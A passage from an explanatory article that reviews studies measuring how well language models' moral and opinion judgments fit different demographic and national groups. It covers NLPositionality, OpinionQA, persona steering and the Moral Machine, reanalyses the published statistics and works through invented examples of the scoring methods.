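*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Delphi, a 2021 model, learned mostly from the moral judgments of educated American crowd workers. GPT-4 had to label each action "good, okay, or bad". The prompt didn't describe any rater, so the test measures how well GPT-4's default answers fit each group's judgments. Both models are long out of date, so the results are of historical interest.

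The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where unpaid participants join studies to learn something about themselves. For the moral task, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings, or about 18 each. The site reaches people in many countries, but they aren't a representative sample of any of them. People under 30 gave 78% of the ratings from volunteers whose age is known (calculated from the published counts). After each rating, the site showed volunteers how an AI and other people from their country had answered, which may have shifted their later ratings toward those answers.

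### The published correlations

The table gives the correlations for the main groups. The country groups are cultural regions from the World Values Survey, and each volunteer is counted in the region where they have lived longest. "Confucian" covers places such as China, Japan and South Korea, and "African-Islamic" covers countries as different as Nigeria, Turkey and Indonesia. Only people in the United States were asked about their ethnicity.

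| Group | Ratings | Original labels | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
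| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| College | 4,489 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| High school | 2,183 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| PhD | 709 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Professional school | 460 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Native American | 103 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Latino | 314 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
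| Women | 4,368 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Men | 4,082 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Non-binary people | 858 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models fit Western, White, college-educated and younger people best, and non-binary people and non-native English speakers worst. They ran a parallel test on hate speech with 484 volunteers and found a broadly similar pattern, with several exceptions.

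There are exceptions in the moral task too. GPT-4's correlation was as high for Confucian as for English-speaking countries, and higher than for Protestant Europe, which includes Germany and Sweden. Its correlation with people who currently live in a Confucian country was 0.77, the highest of any region. Delphi fit Baltic volunteers best, though they gave only 140 ratings. GPT-4's correlation with Muslims was 0.72, almost the same as the 0.73 for Christians, although its correlation with African-Islamic countries was among the lowest. The fit didn't consistently improve with education either, and was worse for people with a PhD than for those who had finished only high school. GPT-4's correlation with Native Americans was the second highest of any ethnic group, although the paper's text lists them among the groups with consistently low correlations.

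The paper suggests that labels resemble the views of the people who provided them. That may explain why the labels align more closely with the views of educated White Americans, but it doesn't fit the results for age. Most of Social Chemistry's crowd workers were in their thirties, yet the labels correlated at 0.66 with the ratings of volunteers aged 30 to 40 and at 0.74 with those of volunteers aged 20 to 30, though the younger group supplied nearly five times as many ratings.

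### Few ratings, low correlations

The published table groups the volunteers in eight ways (by the two measures of country, and by education, ethnicity, gender, native language, age and religion). In all eight, the original labels correlate most highly with the group that gave the most ratings. GPT-4's correlation with that group is the highest, or tied for the highest, in seven. A real tilt toward the groups that gave the most ratings would produce this pattern, but so would attenuation, in which noise in the average of a few ratings lowers correlations.

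The published figures allow a rough correction, which Santy and colleagues didn't make. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per action. If the other regions' ratings were spread evenly over all 300 actions, Confucian countries supplied about 1.8 per action and African-Islamic countries about 1. With each group's alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the correction for attenuation changes GPT-4's correlations as follows:

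- English-speaking countries: 0.74 becomes 0.75
- Confucian countries: 0.74 becomes 0.99
- African-Islamic countries: 0.47 becomes 1.03.

The last figure is above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation and shows how unstable the correction is with so few ratings per action. If alpha for African-Islamic countries were 0.30 instead of the published 0.20, the corrected correlation would be 0.84.

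The assumption of an even spread also seems to be wrong. Santy and colleagues published p-values with a Bonferroni correction for 49 tests. Undoing that correction and calculating the number of actions from each correlation and its p-value gives about 290 actions for English-speaking countries, but only about 86 for Confucian and 64 for African-Islamic countries. Those two regions would then have about six and five ratings per action, respectively, and their averages would be much more reliable than the first correction assumed.

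The next table shows both versions of the correction for GPT-4. All columns to the right of the published correlations are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Group | Alpha | Published correlation | Corrected, assuming 300 actions | Actions implied by p-value | Corrected, with those actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 290 | 0.75 |
| Confucian countries | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 86 | 0.82 |
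| African-Islamic countries | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.03 | 64 | 0.63 |
| White | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 290 | 0.73 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 240 | 0.69 |
| Women | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 290 | 0.75 |
| Non-binary people | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 275 | 0.67 |

The second version is more believable, and it still places African-Islamic countries below English-speaking ones. But with 64 actions, the published 0.47 has a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.64 from chance alone. After correction, the interval is 0.34 to 0.86, which includes the English-speaking countries' 0.75. It would be wider still if it accounted for the choice of volunteers, since the 316 ratings, at about 18 per person, came from some 17 people representing a large part of Africa and Asia.

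The regions also appear to have rated different sets of actions. If one region's set happened to contain more clear-cut cases, its correlation would be higher regardless of its people's moral views.

For ethnicity and gender, the two versions give nearly the same results. The gap between White and Black volunteers shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04 or less, and the gap between women and non-binary people from 0.18 to about 0.08. GPT-4 may really have fit Black and non-binary volunteers somewhat worse, but much of the published difference probably comes from the number of ratings.

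The published ranking therefore doesn't directly show which groups GPT-4 fit better. The corrected figures shouldn't replace it, because they depend on uncertain alphas and assume that each group's ratings were spread evenly over the actions it rated.

Averages can also mislead when a group has few ratings. For "telling a woman what to do", the paper reports that non-binary volunteers found it "okay", with a mean of −0.33 on a scale from −2 to 2 and a variance of 4.33. Three ratings of "very bad", "bad" and "very good" produce those figures. If those were the ratings, nobody in the group thought the action was okay, and a model that output "okay" would match the group's average but none of its members' ratings.

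No one seems to have published a reanalysis of the moral ratings. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reuses only the hate-speech half of the data. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) found that models match a group's ratings of offensive language more often on texts its members agree about.

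### Moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum

A shortage of ratings per item is less of a problem in Russo and colleagues' forum dataset, where each dilemma has 32 judgments on average. They started with all 22,451 dilemmas that users posted on the forum in the second half of 2024 and the 684,360 direct replies. They kept replies that clearly took one side, and treated "not the asshole" as "acceptable" and "you're the asshole" as "unacceptable".

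Language models have trained on this forum and might have memorized its verdicts. Russo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post in neutral language, then asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognized, which left 1,618 dilemmas for the test. This reduces the risk of memorized answers, but the remaining dilemmas may be unusual.

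The study collected as many model verdicts as human verdicts on each dilemma. The model's share of "acceptable" verdicts was close to the human share where at least 90% of commenters agreed, and the errors grew as agreement fell. Some growth is unavoidable, because a share based on 32 answers is least precise near an even split. By a rough calculation, with 32 human and 32 model verdicts per dilemma, even a perfect predictor would be off by about 0.10 when opinion is evenly split and by about 0.04 when 95% agree. The GPT models' error of about 0.34 on the most divided dilemmas is far more than chance would produce, though it's smaller than the error of about 0.50 that a model would make on an even split if it always gave the same verdict.

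Besides the personas with a randomly drawn age and gender, Russo and colleagues tried personas based on scores for age, gender and political leaning, which they inferred from the other Reddit communities where each commenter had posted. The average error was 0.29 with the random personas and 0.27 with the inferred ones, compared with 0.23 to 0.25 for the three GPT models without personas. Pooling the answers of all the models, without personas, gave the lowest average error, 0.22.

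Age, gender and politics may still affect these judgments. The target was the opinion of the whole forum, so personas could help mainly by making the model's answers more varied. Direct information on age and gender was available for only some commenters, and the inferred scores for the rest are guesses.

Describing values in the prompt worked better than describing demographics. Russo and colleagues extracted moral values from commenters' explanations, calculated how common each value was for each topic, and gave the model a random selection of them with every query. The average error fell to 0.08. On the dilemmas with the least agreement, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05, below the roughly 0.10 expected from a perfect predictor if those dilemmas had a typical number of comments. The value frequencies came from explanations across the whole dataset, including those for the test dilemmas, so the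 judgments weren't fully held out. The method needs a test on new dilemmas before anyone relies on these figures.

All ten models in the study are now old. They include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

### Tests from 2026

No published test seems to have scored current models on everyday moral judgments separately for different groups of raters. The closest, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), is about law. It compared 26 models from six companies with 500 people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. Some are close to everyday morality, such as how many hours a 12-year-old can be home alone, or how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them. Others concern contracts, loans or police stops. All the answers are numbers, and the researchers asked every model each question 20 times.

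The models' answers broadly tracked people's, but they were more uniform and more favorable to governments and corporations. The models also tended to answer more like respondents who were White, male, older and more educated. The results for race and education match the direction of those in *NLPositionality*, but the result for age is the opposite. Patel and colleagues call these findings initial and say more systematic research must confirm or reject them.

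That caution is justified for three reasons. Only about half of the 500 people judged what was reasonable, and the others gave the ideal amount, so a comparison with the models' answers has about 250 people to divide into groups. A model that gives nearly the same number every time will also tend to look closer to a group whose members agree with one another. Finally, the researchers removed extreme answers to each question before the analysis because a few huge numbers can distort an average, but a group with unusual views would lose more of its answers than the others.

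Wu and Dreher changed the respondent's traits in the prompt instead. Their five models, the newest from 2025, rated a doctor who either stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. Changing the simulated respondent's age by 15.7 years, the gap in average age between the study's two human samples, changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. Being a student made a similarly small difference. The published human data don't include each person's traits, so they can't show whether real people of different ages differ more than that.

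## Testing on opinion surveys

In *NLPositionality*, about 17 volunteers represented a large part of Africa and Asia. Polling organizations survey thousands of people at a time, chosen to represent a whole population, so their data allow firmer comparisons between groups.

### What surveys offer and what they lack

Pew Research, a US polling organization, recruits its panel by writing to a random sample of home addresses, and it includes households without internet access. It records traits such as age, income, religion and party, so a tester can group the same respondents in many ways. Pew also weights respondents to bring the sample closer to the population. For example, if young men answer less often than other people, those who do answer count for more.

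Surveys ask few moral questions, which is their main drawback for testing moral predictors. The World Values Survey covers more than 70 countries, but only 23 of the 253 questions that *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) took from it concerned ethical values and norms. Pew has asked moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable for a white person to darken their skin for a Halloween costume, but also factual ones, such as how many of the guns in a respondent's home are loaded. A wrong prediction about the guns doesn't show that a model misjudges anyone's moral views.

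Survey answers also become outdated. If retirees' views have changed since a 2017 poll, a new model may predict their current views correctly and still score badly against the poll. A model may also have been trained on the published results of an old poll, which would make its predictions look more accurate than they would be on a new question.

### How OpinionQA scores a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 15 Pew polls, which ran between 2017 and 2021 with about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents each. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and covers 60 US groups, based on 12 traits such as education, religion and marital status. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all of which are now long out of date. The procedure was:

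1. For each question, add up the weighted answers of a group's members to get the share that chose each option.
2. Give the model the question and its lettered options without describing a respondent, so that the test measures default fit.
3. Read off the probability of each letter as the model's next token (the short piece of text it would write next).
4. Leave out the option to refuse, and rescale the other letters' probabilities so that they add up to 100%.
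5. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between the model's spread of answers and the group's, and convert it to a score.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work it takes to turn one spread into the other, where moving all the answers by one option counts as 1. Number the options from 1 to N in their natural order. Then

distance = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|,

where P(k) is the model's share for option k and all lower options together, Q(k) is the same share for the group, and Σ adds up over k from 1 to N − 1. The score for a question is

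score = 1 − distance ÷ (N − 1),

and the group's overall score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose a question asks whether reading a partner's messages is always, sometimes, rarely or never acceptable (all the numbers in this example are invented). The four letters have probabilities of 0.08, 0.48, 0.16 and 0.08, which add up to 0.80. Dividing each by 0.80 gives a spread of 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%. Group A's answers are 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. To match them, we have to move 10% of the answers from "sometimes" to "always" and another 10% from "sometimes" to "rarely":

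distance = 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.20, so the score is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 3 = 0.93.

Group B is stricter, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Here 10% of the answers have to move one step, from "sometimes" to "rarely", and 30% have to move two steps, to "never":

distance = 0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 = 0.70, so the score is 1 − 0.70 ÷ 3 = 0.77.

The next table compares this model with two simpler predictors.

| Predictor | Score for group A | Score for group B |
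|---|---|---|
| The model (10%, 60%, 20%, 10%) | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 25% for every option | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100% for "sometimes" | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The even spread contains no information about people's opinions, yet it scores above 0.8 for both groups and beats the model for group B. A score of 0.8 on OpinionQA is therefore weak evidence of a good fit, and a tester should report the even spread's score next to the model's. The prediction in the bottom row has the same top answer as the model but scores much lower for both groups because it leaves no room for disagreement.

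### Which groups the models matched

Some of the nine models were base models, trained only to continue text from the internet. Developers had trained the others further with human feedback on their answers. The table shows two OpenAI base models (ada and davinci) and two feedback-tuned ones.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
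| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The base models best matched moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's feedback-tuned models best matched liberal, educated and wealthy people. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the crowd workers who gave feedback for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. The groups that all nine models matched poorly included people aged 65 and over, Mormons, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. The link between the crowd workers and these results is only suggestive, since OpenAI hasn't published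 who gave feedback on its commercial models.

Feedback did not make the models fit liberals well. Liberals were the best-matched ideology for text-davinci-003, but their score of 0.721 is lower than any score in the table for either base model. The income gap of 0.016 is tiny. On a four-option question, it equals about a twentieth of one step on the scale, compared with almost a fifth of a step for the gap between liberals and very conservative people.

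Much of the drop in text-davinci-003's scores comes from overconfidence. On most questions, it put more than 99% of the probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compared it with a sharpened version of each group's answers, in which the most popular option gets nearly all of the probability. The model's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. It often chose the answer that most liberals give, but didn't reflect the views of liberals who disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

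The ada model scored highest of the nine models for every ideology and income group, and it was the only one that steering did not improve. A model that spread its probabilities fairly evenly across the answers to every question would produce the same pattern, so ada's high scores may be due more to an even spread than to any knowledge of American opinion.

For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues also calculated how well groups of people match one another. Most models matched the US public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change, and each of the 60 groups matched the public better than any model did. People within a group disagree, so the group's spread of answers resembles the public's in a way that a single confident answer can't. A model's low score therefore doesn't mean that its answers are as far from the average opinion as a partisan's.

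The group a model matched best overall was its best match on only 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall but matched conservatives best on religion. Testers interested in moral judgments should therefore score moral questions separately, because a model's overall lean may not hold for them.

### Describing the group to the model

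To measure steered fit, the researchers chose 500 questions on which groups often disagreed and 22 groups, such as Republicans and Jewish people. They described each group to the model in three ways, as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever description brought the model closest to the group's real answers. This favors steering, because someone predicting unknown answers couldn't tell which description worked best.

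Most models still improved only modestly. Their scores often rose by a similar amount for every group, which left the gaps between groups in place. After steering, text-davinci-002 had the smallest gap.

Steering can even create a gap by exaggerating what makes a group distinctive. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) compared simulated respondents with real ones from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey. On one question with three options, the results were:

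| Respondents | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| White | 45%, 31%, 24% | 45%, 31%, 24% |
| Black | 54%, 20%, 26% | 77%, 3%, 20% |
| Asian | 48%, 22%, 30% | 53%, 14%, 33% |
| Hispanic | 42%, 29%, 30% | 34%, 14%, 52% |

The simulation correctly predicted the most common answer among Black respondents, but it predicted that almost none would choose the middle option, which 20% chose. It got the most common answer among Hispanic respondents wrong. A single question from 2024 can't show how often such errors occur, but it shows that a simulation can closely match White respondents while failing badly for others.

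### What letter probabilities miss

OpinionQA's method suits base models, which continue a text, better than chat models. A chat model may start its reply with a sentence instead of a letter. Suppose that 97% of the probability is on words that begin a polite refusal, 2% on "A" and 1% on "B" (invented numbers). The method discards the 97% and reports a 67% to 33% split, although a user would almost always get a refusal. OpinionQA measures refusals separately, and found rates as low as 1% to 2% in the feedback-tuned models, but it counts a refusal only when the model picks the lettered option for refusing. Models that reason at length before they answer cause a similar problem, because their first token after the question begins the reasoning.

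Even when a chat model answers with a letter, the probability it gives that letter isn't an estimate of how many people would choose it. A model could give "yes" a probability of 99% but, if asked, estimate that 60% of Americans would say yes. Santurkar and colleagues caution that a model whose multiple-choice answers lean one way may not lean that way in ordinary conversation.

One alternative is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They used 84 political questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. The model estimated the percentages for each group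 and question. For comparison, it also answered each question 20 times as a random member of each group.

The direct estimates had a smaller Wasserstein distance from the real answers in 77% of cases. When the model simulated individuals, its answers varied far too little, and often all 20 were the same. The direct estimates varied slightly too much.

Gong and colleagues then compared the errors across ideologies using a regression that adjusts for question content. The table shows how much larger the direct estimates' errors were for each ideology than for moderates.

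| Ideology | Error in the average answer | Error in the whole spread |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | +0.065 | +0.016 |
| Conservative | +0.046 | +0.015 |
| Liberal | +0.008 | +0.003 |
| Very liberal | +0.013 | −0.002 |
| Average error over all groups | 0.147 | 0.090 |

The model predicted the average answer best for moderates. It predicted the full distribution of answers, measured by Wasserstein distance, about equally well for moderates and liberals, and worst for conservatives. The columns reporting these two errors can't be on the same scale, because a Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the averages. As a share of the average error, the extra error for very conservative people was about 44% when predicting the average answer and 18% when predicting the distribution.

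The errors for men and women were almost the same, as were those for White and non-White people. But the non-White group combines Black, Asian, Hispanic and other respondents, so a poor fit for one of them may not show. GPT-4o-mini's training data extend past the survey's publication in March 2023, so they may include some of the results. The model was already old by the time of the 2026 study, so current models may not have these gaps.

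### Demographics or past answers

Surveys also allow predictions about individuals, because each respondent answers many questions. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) had text-davinci-003 predict the answers of 100 respondents from each of OpinionQA's 15 polls, and varied what the prompt revealed about each person.

| Information about the person | Exact answer correct | Correct after merging similar options |
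|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 62% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% | 65% |
| Eight most relevant past answers | 52% | 68% |
| All of these | 54% | 70% |

Eight of a person's past answers improved predictions more than twice as much as the person's demographics and ideology did. Adding demographics and ideology to the past answers gained only 2 points. The researchers selected the past answers automatically by comparing their wording with the new question's.

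Hwang and colleagues also argue that ideology predicts opinions poorly, since about 80% of the pairs of people with similar opinions had different ideologies. That figure means little on its own, because about 84% of all pairs had different ideologies, according to their appendix. Pairs with the same ideology were only 1.2 times as likely as pairs in general to have similar opinions on guns, but 2.3 times as likely on political views (both ratios calculated from the published percentages).

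In a separate test, the model answered as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, and the researchers compared its answer with the majority answer in that group. The two matched 58% of the time for Democrats, 55% for independents and 52% for Republicans. After the researchers merged similar options, such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely", the figures were 67% for independents, 66.5% for Democrats and 64% for Republicans. Republicans came last both times, but merging the options narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest groups from six percentage points to three and put independents slightly ahead of Democrats.

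### An index of unequal accuracy

Jiang and colleagues extended the prediction of individuals to people around the world. Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, turns the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into statements such as "I believe in hell". A model receives up to 200 of a person's statements and has to predict which statements that person chose on other questions. The researchers tested ten models on 800 people, with three sets of 39 questions each.

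Given 200 statements about each person, GPT-4o was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 60.3% given only demographics and 54.8% given no information. It did better on ethical values and norms, at about 78%. Always giving the world's most common answer was right 65% of the time overall, slightly more often than GPT-4o with 200 statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models, only equaled that baseline.

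To measure how unequal the accuracy was, Jiang and colleagues introduced the Value Inequity Index:

index = the average, over traits, of the standard deviation of accuracy across the trait's groups.

If a model's accuracy is 60%, 63% and 66% for people with low, middle and high incomes (invented figures), income contributes about 3 points, or slightly less, depending on the version of the standard deviation used. The paper describes an average over 13 traits, but its detailed results list 16, and the published averages match an average over all 16.

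| Model | Accuracy | Index | Continent | Income | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.7% | 1.94 | 3.85 | 2.68 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 2.55 | 5.09 | 2.65 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 63.7% | 2.87 | 5.37 | 3.33 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 2.97 | 5.55 | 4.05 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 63.5% | 3.03 | 5.67 | 3.39 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7% | 3.14 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.18 |

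Sampling noise inflates this index, like any summary of differences between groups. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that the measured accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure), and that the 800 people are spread evenly over each trait's groups. If the model were equally accurate for every group, the groups' scores would still vary as follows:

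| Trait | Groups | People in each | Expected from noise | GPT-4o (August) | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Income | 3 | 267 | 0.5 | 3.39 | 2.68 |
| Continent | 6 | 133 | 0.7 | 5.67 | 3.85 |
| Country | 70 | 11 | 2.4 | 3.97 | 2.94 |

The differences between men and women could easily be noise, but those between income groups and between continents are much too large to be. Noise probably accounts for much of the difference between countries. Subtracting the variance due to noise reduces GPT-4o's figure from 3.97 to about 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 2.94 to about 1.7.

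Comparisons between models are more reliable than the index values, because all the models predicted the answers of the same 800 people. Llama 3.1 70B and the May version of GPT-4o were equally accurate overall, but Llama's accuracy varied less between groups for each of the 16 traits.

A real difference in accuracy may still come from the people rather than the model. Llama 3.1 8B was most accurate for Oceania, whose respondents all came from New Zealand and gave less varied answers than people on other continents, so a predictor can reach higher accuracy for them. Accuracy was lowest for South America. After Jiang and colleagues trained the model on other people's answers, its accuracy rose by 18 points for South America and 12.5 for Oceania, and the index fell from 2.97 to 2.22. So at least part of the original gap wasn't due to disagreement among South Americans. It would be useful to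 compare the model's index with that of a predictor that always gives the world's most common answer, since such a predictor is also more accurate for groups with typical views.

### Richer information about each person

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a predictor on the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A smaller network combines these numbers with what it has learned about the respondent and the year, and outputs the probability that the person agrees. The predictor did well at reconstructing opinions for years when the survey hadn't asked a question, but only modestly well on questions that nobody in its training data had answered. The second result matters more for moral predictors, because a new moral dilemma usually has no earlier answers.

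The most recent results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose latest revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the study, 1,052 US adults were interviewed by an AI about their lives for two hours each, then completed surveys. The model predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again.

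| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Even a very capable model scored only about 1 point higher with a demographic description of each person than it would have by predicting the most common answer for everyone. Interviews and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. A predictor could exceed that rate. If every question had two options, a predictor that knew each person's usual answer would be right about 88% of the time, by the reasoning given for inconsistent raters in "Choosing how to score each group".

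These averages don't show whether interviews help every group equally, but the study also measured differences between groups. Simulations based on demographics tied people's attitudes too closely to their ideology, which makes liberals and conservatives look more different than they are. Using interviews and survey answers together removed 60% of the excess. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found the same exaggeration in "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people. The twins of conservatives opposed regulation more consistently than real conservatives did. The twins also matched people's average judgment of what was fair, but their judgments varied less, so they too left out some of the disagreement.

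*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) recommends combining predictions with real answers and correcting the predictions separately for each group being compared. In an invented example, a model predicts that 70% of a group will approve of a policy, but approval among the members who took a survey is 12 points lower than the model predicted for them. The corrected estimate is 58%. The correction has to come from members of that group because the model's errors may differ in other groups. A correction based on only a handful of respondents is unstable, so the groups that most need real answers are often those with the fewest respondents.

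## Testing across countries with the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine has collected far more moral judgments than an opinion survey usually does, and from nearly every country. However, its respondents are people who happened to visit a website, not a representative sample.

### Forty million decisions about crashes

Visitors to the Moral Machine website decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, when either choice kills someone. In one dilemma, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy in the car. Each session has 13 such dilemmas. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

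The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Six concerned the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer of them, young or elderly, female or male, fit or overweight, and high or low social status. The other three were whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve.

About 493,000 participants also completed an optional survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

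### The average marginal component effect

The study measures each preference by its *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). For age, this is the probability of sparing the young minus the probability of sparing the elderly, averaged over all the other attributes. Here is an example with invented counts:

| | Dilemmas | Spared the young | Spared the elderly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
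| Car must swerve to spare the young | 200 | 140 (70%) | 60 (30%) | 0.40 |
| Car must stay on course to spare the young | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 0.60 |

The effect of age is the average of the two differences, 0.50. In the same 400 dilemmas, people kept the car on course in 60 + 160 = 220 and made it swerve in 180, so the effect of staying on course is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. One set of decisions can yield several effects because the dilemmas vary the attributes independently.

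Since each dilemma spares exactly one side, an effect can be converted into a share of decisions:

share = (1 + effect) ÷ 2.

In dilemmas that tested age, people worldwide spared the young about 74.5% of the time (an effect of 0.49). Only the preferences for sparing humans and for sparing more lives were similarly strong.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 participants. They standardized each of the nine effects, so that every attribute varied equally across countries, and then used hierarchical clustering. This method starts with every country on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It produced three large clusters:

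| Cluster | Includes | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, high-status, female and fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

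All three clusters favored pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers, to about the same degree.

The clusters differ mostly in the strength of their preferences. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), Japan had the weakest preference of the 130 countries for sparing the larger group, but its effect was still 0.374. By the formula above, Japanese participants spared the larger group about 69% of the time. The Moral Machine's website also publishes scores that run from 0 for the country with the lowest effect to 1 for the highest, so a tester who used those scores could mistake a clear preference for indifference.

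### Scoring a model against a country

To score a model, a tester gives it the same kinds of dilemmas, calculates its effects from its choices, and measures how far they are from the country's:

distance = √(Σ(model's effect − country's effect)²),

where Σ adds up over the attributes. A small distance doesn't show that the model knows how countries differ, because most of it can come from effects that point the same way everywhere. Take two attributes and two invented countries, both of which prefer to spare more lives and people of higher status. One model gives the same answers for both countries, and the other changes its answers with the country.

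| | More lives | Higher status | Distance from that country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.60 | 0.10 | |
| Country B | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Unchanging model, for A and B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.16 from each |
| Adapting model, for A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Adapting model, for B | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The adapting model reproduces the difference between the countries exactly, but its distance is three times as large as the unchanging model's, entirely because it underestimates how much people in both countries care about saving more lives. To test separately whether a model captures the differences between countries, a tester can subtract the human average over countries from the human effects, and the model's average from the model's effects. The adapting model's distance then falls to 0, while the unchanging model's stays at 0.16.

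### Nineteen models in 107 languages

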